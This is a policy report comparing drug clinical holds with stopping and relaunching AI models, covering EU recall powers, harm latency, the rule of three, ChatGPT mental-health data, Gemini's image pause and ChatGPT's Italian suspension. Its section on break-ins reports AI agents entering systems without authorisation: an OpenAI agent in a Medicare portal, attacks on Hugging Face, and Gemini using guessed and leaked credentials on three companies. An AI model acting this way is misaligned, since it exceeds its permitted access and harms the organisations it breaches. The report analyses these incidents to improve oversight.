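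In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting large amounts of computing power in third countries, but it leaves open whether using a hosted model is an export. It also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put model weights on the list of controlled exports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government thus gave up its clearest legal basis for controlling a model. By early December, no second order like the one of 12 June appeared to have become public.

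### The European Commission's power to recall a model

European officials were frustrated to find in June that their access to the models depended on decisions in Washington, Semafor reported. The EU has a power of its own over models on its market, under the AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission enforces it through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main stages:

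1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can demand access to the model and evaluate it (Article 92).
3. It usually opens a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may then make binding.
4. It can require the provider to meet its legal obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it (Article 93).
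5. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The European Commission's power is closer to a clinical hold than the American directive was, because a published law on AI models sets out both the power and the steps for using it. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights in EU Regulation 2019/1020. Unlike the FDA, the Commission does not have to attempt a dialogue before acting.

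On a literal reading, the harm standard is also vaguest for the most drastic measures, withdrawal and recall. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat this condition, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

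So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 93 against any model.

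Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026), so it no longer has to weigh the risk of these systems case by case. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities can also use data-protection law against AI systems, as Italy did against ChatGPT in 2023.

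## How long does harm take to show?

Latency is the time between a person's exposure to a drug or an AI model and the point at which somebody can detect the harm. It limits every stopping rule, because companies and governments cannot respond to harm that nobody has noticed. Even under a rule to stop at the first injury, more people may take the drug or use the model before that injury is detected. The FDA can partly avoid this delay by acting on a suspicion, as it did with evenamide, or on results in animals, but animals and earlier participants also take time to fall ill.

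The delays in the table run from under an hour to about two decades.

| Case | Harm or fault | Delay before anyone detected it |
|---|---|---|
| TGN1412, 2006 | Cytokine storm | 50 to 90 minutes |
| Tay, 2016 | Racist and sexist posts | Hours |
| Gene therapy in Pennsylvania, 1999 | Fatal immune reaction | Less than a day |
| GPT‑4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | About three days |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | Brain damage | Five or six daily doses |
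| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | Unauthorised access to files | Up to 54 days |
| Fialuridine, 1993 | Liver failure | Nine weeks or more |
| Gemini in three companies' systems, 2026 | Unauthorised access | Two to three months |
| Rofecoxib, a painkiller | Heart attacks and strokes | Months or years of use |
| Gene therapies for inherited immune deficiency | Leukaemia | Years |
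| Diethylstilbestrol | Cancer in patients' daughters | 15 to 22 years in the first cases |

Harm from most of the drugs took time to show because the damage had to build up before it caused symptoms. In the AI cases, the fault was usually present from the start, but people took time to notice it.

### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From about 1940, American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women on the theory that some miscarriages and premature births happened because the mother produced too little oestrogen. Research published in 1953 found that DES prevented neither, according to *DES*, a short history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But doctors kept prescribing it to pregnant women until 1971. By then it had reached an estimated 5 to 10 million Americans, counting the women and the children they were carrying.

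The first sign that DES, a drug given to pregnant women, was harmful appeared in their children. In the 1960s, doctors at the Vincent Memorial Hospital in Boston diagnosed vaginal cancer in seven patients aged 15 to 22 within three years. They had never seen it in anyone so young, as *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* recounts. The disease was clear-cell adenocarcinoma, which typically develops in elderly women, according to the National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fourteenth Edition*. Researchers looked into the patients' family histories and in 1971 reported a link between the cancer and DES. That year the FDA told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women, but doctors in Europe continued until 1978.

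The cancer was one of the rarest effects of DES. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that about one in 1,000 "DES daughters", the women exposed in the womb, developed it. That is 40 times the usual risk. Problems with fertility and pregnancy were far more common:

| Risk up to the age of 45 | DES daughters | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33% | 15% |
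| Ectopic pregnancy | 15% | 3% |
| Miscarriage in the second trimester | 16% | 2% |
| Premature delivery | 53% | 18% |
| Stillbirth | 9% | 3% |
| Death of a newborn | 8% | 1% |

On these figures, the drug made roughly 180 daughters infertile for every one who developed the cancer. Yet the cancer was noticed first, because seven cases of a disease of old age in teenagers and young women stood out at once. Infertility could not show until the daughters tried to have children, and even then it was hard to link to a drug, because 15% of other women had the same problem.

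After 1971 doctors searched their records and contacted many of the women who had taken DES, so that their daughters could have regular examinations, but they never found many others. No medical test can show whether someone was exposed to DES in the past, and by the time people asked whether they had been, their mothers' doctors had often retired or died.

The risk also continued past youth. Noller complained in *In Utero Exposure to DES* that doctors were wrongly telling exposed women they were too old to worry. Later research found a second, smaller peak in the cancer at about age 42. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born from 1947 to 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, with women born earlier. The later-born women had about 1.8 times the expected number of cases at ages 60 to 64, but no excess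 at 55 to 59. The estimates are rough because the cancer is rare. They may also understate the risk to exposed women, because the researchers knew only when the women were born, and most of their mothers had never taken DES.

Researchers are now studying the grandchildren of women who took DES. The National Cancer Institute reports that the granddaughters are more likely to have irregular periods than other women their age and may have higher rates of infertility, and that grandchildren of both sexes may have slightly higher rates of cancer and birth defects. The numbers are still too small for researchers to be sure.

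### What can a trial without injuries rule out?

Suppose that n people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular injury. The risk may still be above zero. If each person independently has the same chance p of the injury, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high risk makes such a clean result unlikely, so statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

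(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, the rule of three, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They addressed it to surgeons who might otherwise conclude from a run of successful operations that a technique was safe, and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

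For a Phase 3 trial of 3,000 people, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A drug could therefore cause liver failure in one patient in 1,000 even if no one in the trial developed it. If a million people took the drug after approval, about 1,000 could develop liver failure.

The approximation is meant for groups of more than 30. For six people it gives 50%, but the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. If all six men who received TGN1412 had stayed well, the risk of a cytokine storm at that dose could still have been more than one in three, because a group that small reliably reveals only very common reactions.

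Treating an upper limit as a best estimate overstates the risk, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement grows when people combine several such limits. For example, if none of 3,000 participants has liver failure, kidney failure or a stroke, the upper limit for each injury is one in 1,000, and adding the three limits gives three in 1,000. But the correct upper limit for the risk of at least one of them is still one in 1,000, because no participant had any of the three.

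A more serious problem is that the rule assumes the researchers would have seen every injury. Suppose they would see only a share f, because the other injuries appear after follow-up ends or because nobody is looking for them. The trial then puts a limit of 3/n on the injuries that researchers can see, which occur at a rate of f × p, and the limit on the true risk is

p ≈ 3/(f × n)

If researchers would detect only a tenth of the injuries, a trial of 3,000 people with no observed injuries can't rule out a risk as high as one in 100. If they would detect none, the trial can't put an upper limit on the risk, however many people take part.

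The simple calculation would have greatly underestimated the risk of longer treatment with fialuridine. None of the 67 patients who took the drug for two to four weeks had apparent liver damage, which would put the upper limit on the risk at about 4.5%, but seven of 15 patients in the longer trial had liver failure. The 4.5% limit was reasonable for damage that appears within a few weeks, but nobody had yet tested longer treatment.

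A trial of DES that ended at birth could not have found any cases of the cancer, and even a very large trial that followed every daughter for decades might have missed it. If 3,000 pregnant women had taken the drug, about 1,500 would have had daughters. At a risk of one in 1,000, there would have been a 22% chance that none of those daughters developed the cancer.

### Users, rates and days

A similar sum gives the number of people an AI product harms before somebody stops it:

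people harmed = users × harm rate × time until the stop

Suppose a service with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, harms one person per million users per week. This rate is invented for illustration. If the company stops the service after three days, it will have harmed about 214 people (500 × 3/7). The next table applies the same rate to other delays and to a trial of 3,000 people.

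| Time until the stop | 500 million weekly users | 3,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 71 | Less than 0.001 |
| Three days | 214 | 0.001 |
| Eight weeks | 4,000 | 0.02 |
| One year | 26,000 | 0.16 |

A developer can reduce the total number of cases by releasing a product to fewer people at first. With 1% of the users, there would be about two cases in three days. The formula assumes a constant rate from the first day. If harm builds up with use, as it did with fialuridine, few people will be injured in the first days, and a quick stop will prevent more injuries than the formula suggests.

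Faults are also easier to notice in a large service. At the invented rate, a trial of 3,000 people would take more than six years to produce one expected case, while the large service would produce 500 a week. Even if only one in 100 of those affected complained in public, five people a week would report the same fault. This is roughly how users exposed Tay and the GPT‑4o update so quickly, since both faults were easy to recognise.

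Slow, private harm is much harder to notice. Someone who gradually becomes more isolated may not connect this with a chatbot, and may not want to publish the conversations. Other users become isolated for unrelated reasons. Doubling the number of users doubles both groups, so the cases caused by the chatbot remain the same share of the total. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing users with similar people who use the product less or not at all, and following both groups long enough for the harm to appear.

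### Is ChatGPT harming people's mental health?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had more than 800 million weekly users by then, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the percentages amount to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

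These numbers are large, but they are counts of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot for help. OpenAI gave no figure for similar people who do not use ChatGPT.

The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI compares its method to a medical test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 300 out of a million users have symptoms of psychosis or mania. If the method catches 240 of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it will flag about 740 people, or 0.074%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but in this example the true figure is 0.03%, and about two-thirds of the people flagged don't have these symptoms.

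A small effect could easily be missed in such figures. At a hypothetical rate of one case per million users per week, ChatGPT would cause 800 cases a week among its 800 million users. If all of them were cases of psychosis or mania, they would add about 0.14% to the 560,000 that OpenAI already counts, and a slight change in how it counts could hide that increase.

OpenAI's evidence about how its models behaved is stronger. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious difficulty, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT‑5 than from GPT‑4o. The company also ran automated tests on difficult conversations, comparing the new version with the GPT‑5 it had released in August:

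| Subject of the conversation | August version, acceptable answers | New version, acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |

OpenAI wrote the definition of an acceptable answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the newer tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, so the low scores do not mean that ChatGPT usually answered badly. Still, the August version did best on suicide and self-harm, the only one of the three subjects that OpenAI had long included in its standard safety tests. Differences in test difficulty may partly explain this, but it is what one would expect if companies mostly fix the problems they measure.

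Nearly three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI said in the same post that it would add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. Until then, the standard tests covered neither problem, so f in the formula above was close to zero.

Some families have gone to court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them before he took his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. A lawsuit can bring private conversations to light and let a court examine one case closely. But even if the parents proved every allegation, that would not show how often such harm occurs.

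OpenAI's public evidence shows that very many vulnerable people use ChatGPT and that earlier versions answered some of them badly. It is reasonable to suspect that these answers made some of them worse. The figures are not enough to work out how many, or whether they outnumber the people ChatGPT helped.

### Break-ins that took months to discover

Harm that is neither slow nor private can also stay hidden. In two cases in 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests by the agents' developers. The organisations had not chosen to try the models, and the break-ins came to light months later.

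OpenAI asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The dates are in Australian time.

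| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the case public | 97 |

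Nobody seems to have been looking for a break-in during most of the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because in July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. Services Australia had not noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

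The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but admitted it should have told the people affected much sooner.

The direct harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the delay was still risky, because for 84 days Services Australia did not know about a weakness that let an outsider run commands on its server without a password, and an attacker could have found it too.

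OpenAI had one advantage over the doctors who had prescribed DES: it had kept records of what its agents did, so it could search them for harm it had missed. It has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving its agents.

Google's case began in May, when Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave a Gemini model a task involving a fictional company. The model had internet access, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's system. It also found login details in public online repositories and used them to enter two other companies' systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

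In late July, two to three months after the break-ins, Irregular told the affected AI developers about the problem. Google confirmed the break-ins publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not needed to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and the model had stopped by itself each time. That is some reassurance about the model but very little about the monitoring, because Google might not have found out until July if Gemini had carried on.

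## What must change before a trial or an AI feature restarts?

A trial on clinical hold can restart only after the FDA tells the sponsor that it may proceed. Under 21 CFR 312.42(e), the FDA allows this once the sponsor has corrected the deficiencies named in the hold or otherwise satisfied the agency that the trial can go ahead. The second option means sponsors do not always have to change the trial. If the FDA stopped a trial over a suspected danger to the heart, good evidence that the danger does not exist may be enough.

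In Italy in 2023, OpenAI had to meet a regulator's published demands before it could offer ChatGPT again. Google faced no such conditions with Gemini's images of people, which it brought back when it chose to.

### What a sponsor has to send

The hold letter lists the steps the sponsor must take. According to NIH, these may include new studies, changes to the manufacturing process or a revised trial design.

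Some faults are much quicker to fix than others. The FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include a plan to dose everyone at the same time with a product that could cause an unpredictable acute reaction, much as happened with TGN1412 in London. The sponsor can fix that by rewriting the plan. The examples also include animal data that do not support the proposed dose or length of treatment. In that case, the sponsor may have to run a new animal study, or settle for a lower dose or a shorter trial.

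The sponsor's complete response must address every issue that led to the hold. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) tells sponsors to leave out everything else, even if the hold letter raised other matters, and to put "clinical hold complete response" in large, bold capitals at the top of the cover letter. These instructions are meant to help the agency reply within its 30-day limit, which starts only when it has received a response it considers complete.

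If something is missing, the 30-day review does not begin, and the manual for the FDA's drug centre, CDER, requires staff to tell the sponsor within 14 days. If the sponsor sends extra information during the review, the FDA can start a new 30-day period from the date the information arrives.

The FDA can continue a hold even after a complete response. CDER's manual distinguishes between addressing a deficiency and resolving it. If the FDA asks whether a drug damages the liver, and the sponsor submits a well-run animal study showing that it does, the sponsor has addressed the question and so is entitled to a reply within 30 days, but it has not resolved the problem. The FDA can continue the hold for that reason, or because the response reveals a new deficiency. Alternatively, it can lift the hold or replace it with a partial one, for example by allowing the trial to go ahead with restrictions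 the sponsor had not proposed.

The regulation does not limit how many times this can happen. Marc Scheineson, the former FDA official who criticised the agency's late questions, said that some trials go through three, four or five rounds of questions and never come off hold (Pink Sheet, *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, 2023). A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA on the science can ask for a meeting and suggest that the agency invite outside experts, but the FDA decides whether to do so.

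To reactivate an IND that the FDA made inactive after a year or more on hold, the sponsor has to submit a new plan and wait up to 30 days, as it would for a new application. If the FDA terminated an IND because of an immediate danger, the agency can reinstate it once the sponsor has shown how it will eliminate that danger.

### How long do holds last?

*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 cancer drug holds that became public between 2016 and 2021. Toxicity accounted for 29, manufacturing for seven and other causes for three. Clinical Leader (2024) reports on another study, which covered 33 public holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. About 80% had ended by the time the study closed, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The table also includes the FDA's study of its own records,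 which covered new INDs that CDER put on hold within the first 30 days.

| Holds | Number | Time until the FDA lifted them |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs, toxicity | 29 | Median of 74 days |
| Cancer drugs, manufacturing | 7 | Median of 108 days |
| Cell and gene therapies | 33 | Average of 6.2 months, for the 80% lifted |
| New INDs at CDER, 2012–2013 | 125 | Median of 111 days, for the 64 lifted within a year |

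Sponsors resolved toxicity holds faster than manufacturing holds. This is likely because a sponsor can often respond to a side effect by changing the trial, with a lower dose or more frequent blood tests, whereas a new manufacturing process requires making and testing new batches. But seven holds are too few to be sure that the difference is real.

The study of cell and gene therapies supports this explanation. The most common reason for a hold was a side effect or a patient's death, and the FDA most often asked the sponsor to amend the trial plan. In such cases, the same drug may be given to people again, with changes to who receives it, the dose or how closely doctors monitor them.

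The averages make holds look shorter than they are because they leave out those that had not ended. The median of 111 days in the FDA's study covers only the 64 of 125 INDs that came off hold within a year. The median for all 125 would be the 63rd-shortest hold, which was the second-longest of those 64. The longest of the 64 took 341 days, so the typical hold in the whole group probably lasted most of a year. According to the FDA, 76% of the INDs for rare diseases came off hold within the year, compared with 45% of those for common diseases.

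Another limitation of the studies of cancer drugs and of cell and gene therapies is that they include only holds that sponsors made public. The Pink Sheet's figures show 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022, more than twice as many as the study of those therapies found in three years. The missing holds may also differ from the public ones. Snyder and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold, while large companies lost nothing. Large companies may therefore have less reason to tell investors about holds, so researchers would know less about how those holds ended.

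The FDA lifts a hold when it considers the risk acceptable on the evidence it has at the time, so a drug may still prove unsafe after its trials restart. In January 2022 the FDA imposed a partial hold on trials of magrolimab, Gilead's experimental drug for blood cancers, and lifted it that April. In February 2024 Gilead announced that it was ending a large trial in acute myeloid leukaemia because the drug was not working and patients taking it had a higher risk of death. The FDA then put the trials in that disease and a related one on full hold.

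### The return of natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody used to treat multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells damage the brain and spinal cord. It stops many of these cells from passing from the blood into the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year's results from two trials that were still running.

On 28 February 2005 the manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales of natalizumab and stopped giving it in trials. Two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often fatal or severely disabling, and one had died. The FDA put the trials on hold. A third case soon came to light in a man who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had died in 2003. His doctors had thought he had a brain tumour.

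PML comes from a virus that many healthy people carry without knowing it. Natalizumab probably lets the virus spread in the brain by keeping out the immune cells that would fight it. Keeping immune cells out of the brain is also how the drug helps patients, so the manufacturers could not remove the danger by making the drug differently. They could only measure the risk and try to limit it.

Specialists used neurological examinations, brain scans and tests for the virus to look for PML in about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab in trials for an average of 18 months. Yousry and colleagues published the results in 2006. The specialists investigated 44 suspicious cases and ruled out PML in 43, while one remained uncertain. That left the three known cases, or about one for every 1,000 people treated. With so few cases, the estimate was imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2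 to 2.8 per 1,000.

The FDA allowed a trial to resume in February 2006. The next month it consulted an advisory committee, which met in public and voted unanimously to let the drug return to the market. In June the FDA agreed, with these restrictions:

- Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to join a special distribution programme, called TOUCH.
- Patients were to take natalizumab without other drugs that affect the immune system. Both of the people with multiple sclerosis who developed PML had also been taking interferon beta.
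- Patients needed a brain scan before they started, so that doctors could later tell new damage from old.
- Staff had to ask about new symptoms before every infusion. Doctors had to examine patients after three months, after six months and then every six months.

Alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, had come back under restrictions four years earlier, so this was not a new idea.

The restrictions did not prevent PML. In 2012, Bloomgren and colleagues reported 212 confirmed cases among about 99,600 people treated worldwide through the end of February that year. This rate, 2.1 per 1,000, was twice the 2006 estimate but within its range of uncertainty. Many of the patients who developed PML had taken natalizumab alone, so avoiding other immune drugs was not enough to prevent it.

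Continued monitoring was more useful because it showed who was most at risk. Bloomgren and colleagues identified three risk factors: antibodies to the virus in the blood, more than two years of treatment, and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. Patients with all three had a risk of about 11 per 1,000, compared with below 0.1 per 1,000 for those without the antibodies. Doctors could then test a patient's blood and choose another treatment if the risk was too high.

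The case for bringing natalizumab back was that it had reduced relapses by about two-thirds in its main trial, and many patients had done badly on other drugs. A risk of one in 1,000 may be worth taking for someone who is steadily losing the ability to walk, provided they know about it. The stronger criticism is that the FDA approved the drug too early, in 2004, before it knew about this risk.

### Gemini draws people again

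When Google stopped Gemini from making images of people in February 2024, it promised to test the feature extensively before bringing it back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped this would take a few weeks, but it took six months.

Google announced the return in late August, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, an early version would go first to paying subscribers, in English, and then gradually to more users and languages. The feature would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

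These limits deal with deepfakes and abuse, which Google had already been trying to prevent. They have little to do with the inaccurate pictures and refusals of harmless requests that led to the pause.

Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reported that the new model had guardrails to avoid overcorrecting for diversity, which would address the first of the February faults. Google's own post was less specific. It listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets (collections of test requests), red-teaming exercises (in which testers try to make a product misbehave) and "clear product principles". It did not include test results, the standard the feature had to meet to pass, or any mention of the February faults. Google said only that it had made "significant progress" and that not every image would be perfect.

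Google may well have fixed the problem. A delay of six months instead of a few weeks suggests that it took the work seriously, and it sensibly released the feature to fewer people first. A drug sponsor might also restart with a small group, but it would have to describe the group, the checks and the next step in its trial plan. Google did not say what it would look for among the early users or what would make it stop again. Paying subscribers who write in English may also use the feature differently from everyone else, so a good result with them would not show how it would behave in other languages.

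### ChatGPT's month away from Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Unlike the American order against Fable 5, the Italian order was based on people's location rather than their nationality, so OpenAI did not have to shut down the service everywhere.

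On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to have the order suspended. Most of the demands had a deadline of 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data to train its models
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
- let people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, object to the use of their data
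- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age when the service returned.

OpenAI had longer to meet two other demands. It had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, and until the end of September to introduce a proper system for checking ages, with a plan for that system due by the end of May.

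ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. OpenAI had published more information, added a form for objecting to the use of data, and asked users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. It said it could not yet correct false statements about people but offered to delete them. The Garante welcomed the changes and continued its investigation.

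The restart was quick partly because most of the conditions concerned notices, forms and legal grounds. OpenAI could write these in a few weeks, and the Garante could check many of them on the website. The Garante did not require OpenAI to show that ChatGPT had become more accurate about people, which would have been much harder. Asking users to state their age was also a weak safeguard, since a child could lie.

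In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Its investigation had found, among other things, that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled it in March 2026. ChatGPT remained available in Italy throughout, because its return had depended on the conditions set in April 2023, not on the investigation's outcome.

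### Do AI relaunches lack conditions?

The Italian case shows that AI restarts sometimes have conditions. The US government also restored access to Fable 5 after Anthropic made commitments that the Commerce Secretary listed in a letter. It is more useful to compare restarts on three points: whether there is a written condition, whether somebody outside the company decides if it has been met, and whether the proof is published.

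| Restart | Written condition | Outside judge | Published proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial after a clinical hold | Yes, in the hold letter | The FDA | Not required |
| Natalizumab, 2006 | Yes, in the rules of the distribution programme | The FDA, advised by a committee | Yes, the search for further cases of PML |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Only a promise of extensive testing | None | No results in the announcement |
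| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Yes, published with deadlines | The Garante | New notices and forms, but no test results |

Only natalizumab had all three. An ordinary clinical hold has the first two, but 21 CFR 312.42(e) does not require the sponsor or the FDA to publish the evidence that ended the hold. In this respect, the public could learn more about ChatGPT's return to Italy than about many restarted drug trials, because anyone could read the Garante's demands and check whether OpenAI had added the forms.

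The terms for a restart depend more on who stopped the product than on whether it was a drug or an AI model. The Garante stopped ChatGPT and set the terms for its return, as the FDA does with a trial, whereas Google stopped its own feature and set its own terms. A drug sponsor that pauses a trial voluntarily can also set its own terms, but it knows that the FDA may impose a hold if the trial restarts too soon. Google faced no regulator with comparable power over inaccurate pictures in August 2024.

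Google could have written conditions covering much of what went wrong in February, although companies could object that an AI feature's faults are too vague for that. Nobody can specify the correct picture of a football team, but Google could have tested requests that name a particular kind of person or a historical setting and counted how often the pictures didn't match. It could also have counted refusals of harmless requests and checked that an open request still produced a varied group. The feature would have had to pass all three tests at once.

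If an image generator handled 3,000 suitable requests without producing a wrong picture, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at one in 1,000, at least for requests of that kind. The search for further cases of PML covered about as many people, and a computer can generate 3,000 pictures far faster than doctors can examine 3,000 patients. Judging the pictures would take longer than generating them, but a company of Google's size could manage it. Choosing requests that resemble what users will really ask for is harder. It matters who sets the test, because a company that wants its feature back has a reason to choose easy requests.

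## Can a whole class of treatments or AI systems be stopped at once?

The FDA can stop trials of a drug that has harmed nobody if a similar drug has caused harm. US rules provide no single order for stopping a whole class, so the agency puts each investigational new drug application (IND) on hold individually, treating injuries in one trial as evidence about the risk in others. Governments have banned some uses of AI, as the EU did with systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but none appears to have suspended a class of AI models because one of them caused harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work, but their competitors were free to continue.

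After Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999, the FDA halted every trial at one institute because the same people ran them. In the cases below, the trials tested treatments that work by the same mechanism.

### Leukaemia in the French gene therapy trial

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) lack a working copy of a gene that immune cells need to develop. Without treatment, they usually die of infections as infants. Starting in 1999, researchers at the Necker Hospital in Paris took blood stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. Nine of the first ten boys gained a working immune system. By the end of 2002, two of them had developed leukaemia, nearly three years after treatment.

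Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues described in *Science* in 2003 how the treatment had caused it:

1. A retrovirus copies its genes permanently into a cell's chromosomes, at a place the researchers cannot choose.
2. It also carries an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that makes nearby genes more active.
3. In both boys, the virus had landed in or near LMO2, a gene that helps to control the growth of early blood cells, and the enhancer had switched it on.
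4. The affected cell multiplied, and its descendants acquired further mutations until they became leukaemia.

This was unlikely to be an isolated accident, because each child receives so many modified cells. Suppose, to take invented figures, that one insertion in 100,000 switches on LMO2 and that a child receives ten million modified cells with one insertion each. About 100 of those cells would have the dangerous insertion. Most such cells would never become cancerous, but every child treated this way would receive some.

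After the first case, the FDA stopped three American trials that closely resembled the French one. After the second, in January 2003, it stopped 27 trials that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells, including trials for other diseases. Gene therapies that used other viruses or altered other kinds of cell could continue. An advisory committee met in February, and in April the agency began letting trials resume after reviewing each one. It reserved the SCID-X1 treatment for children who had no suitable bone marrow donor or whose transplant had failed.

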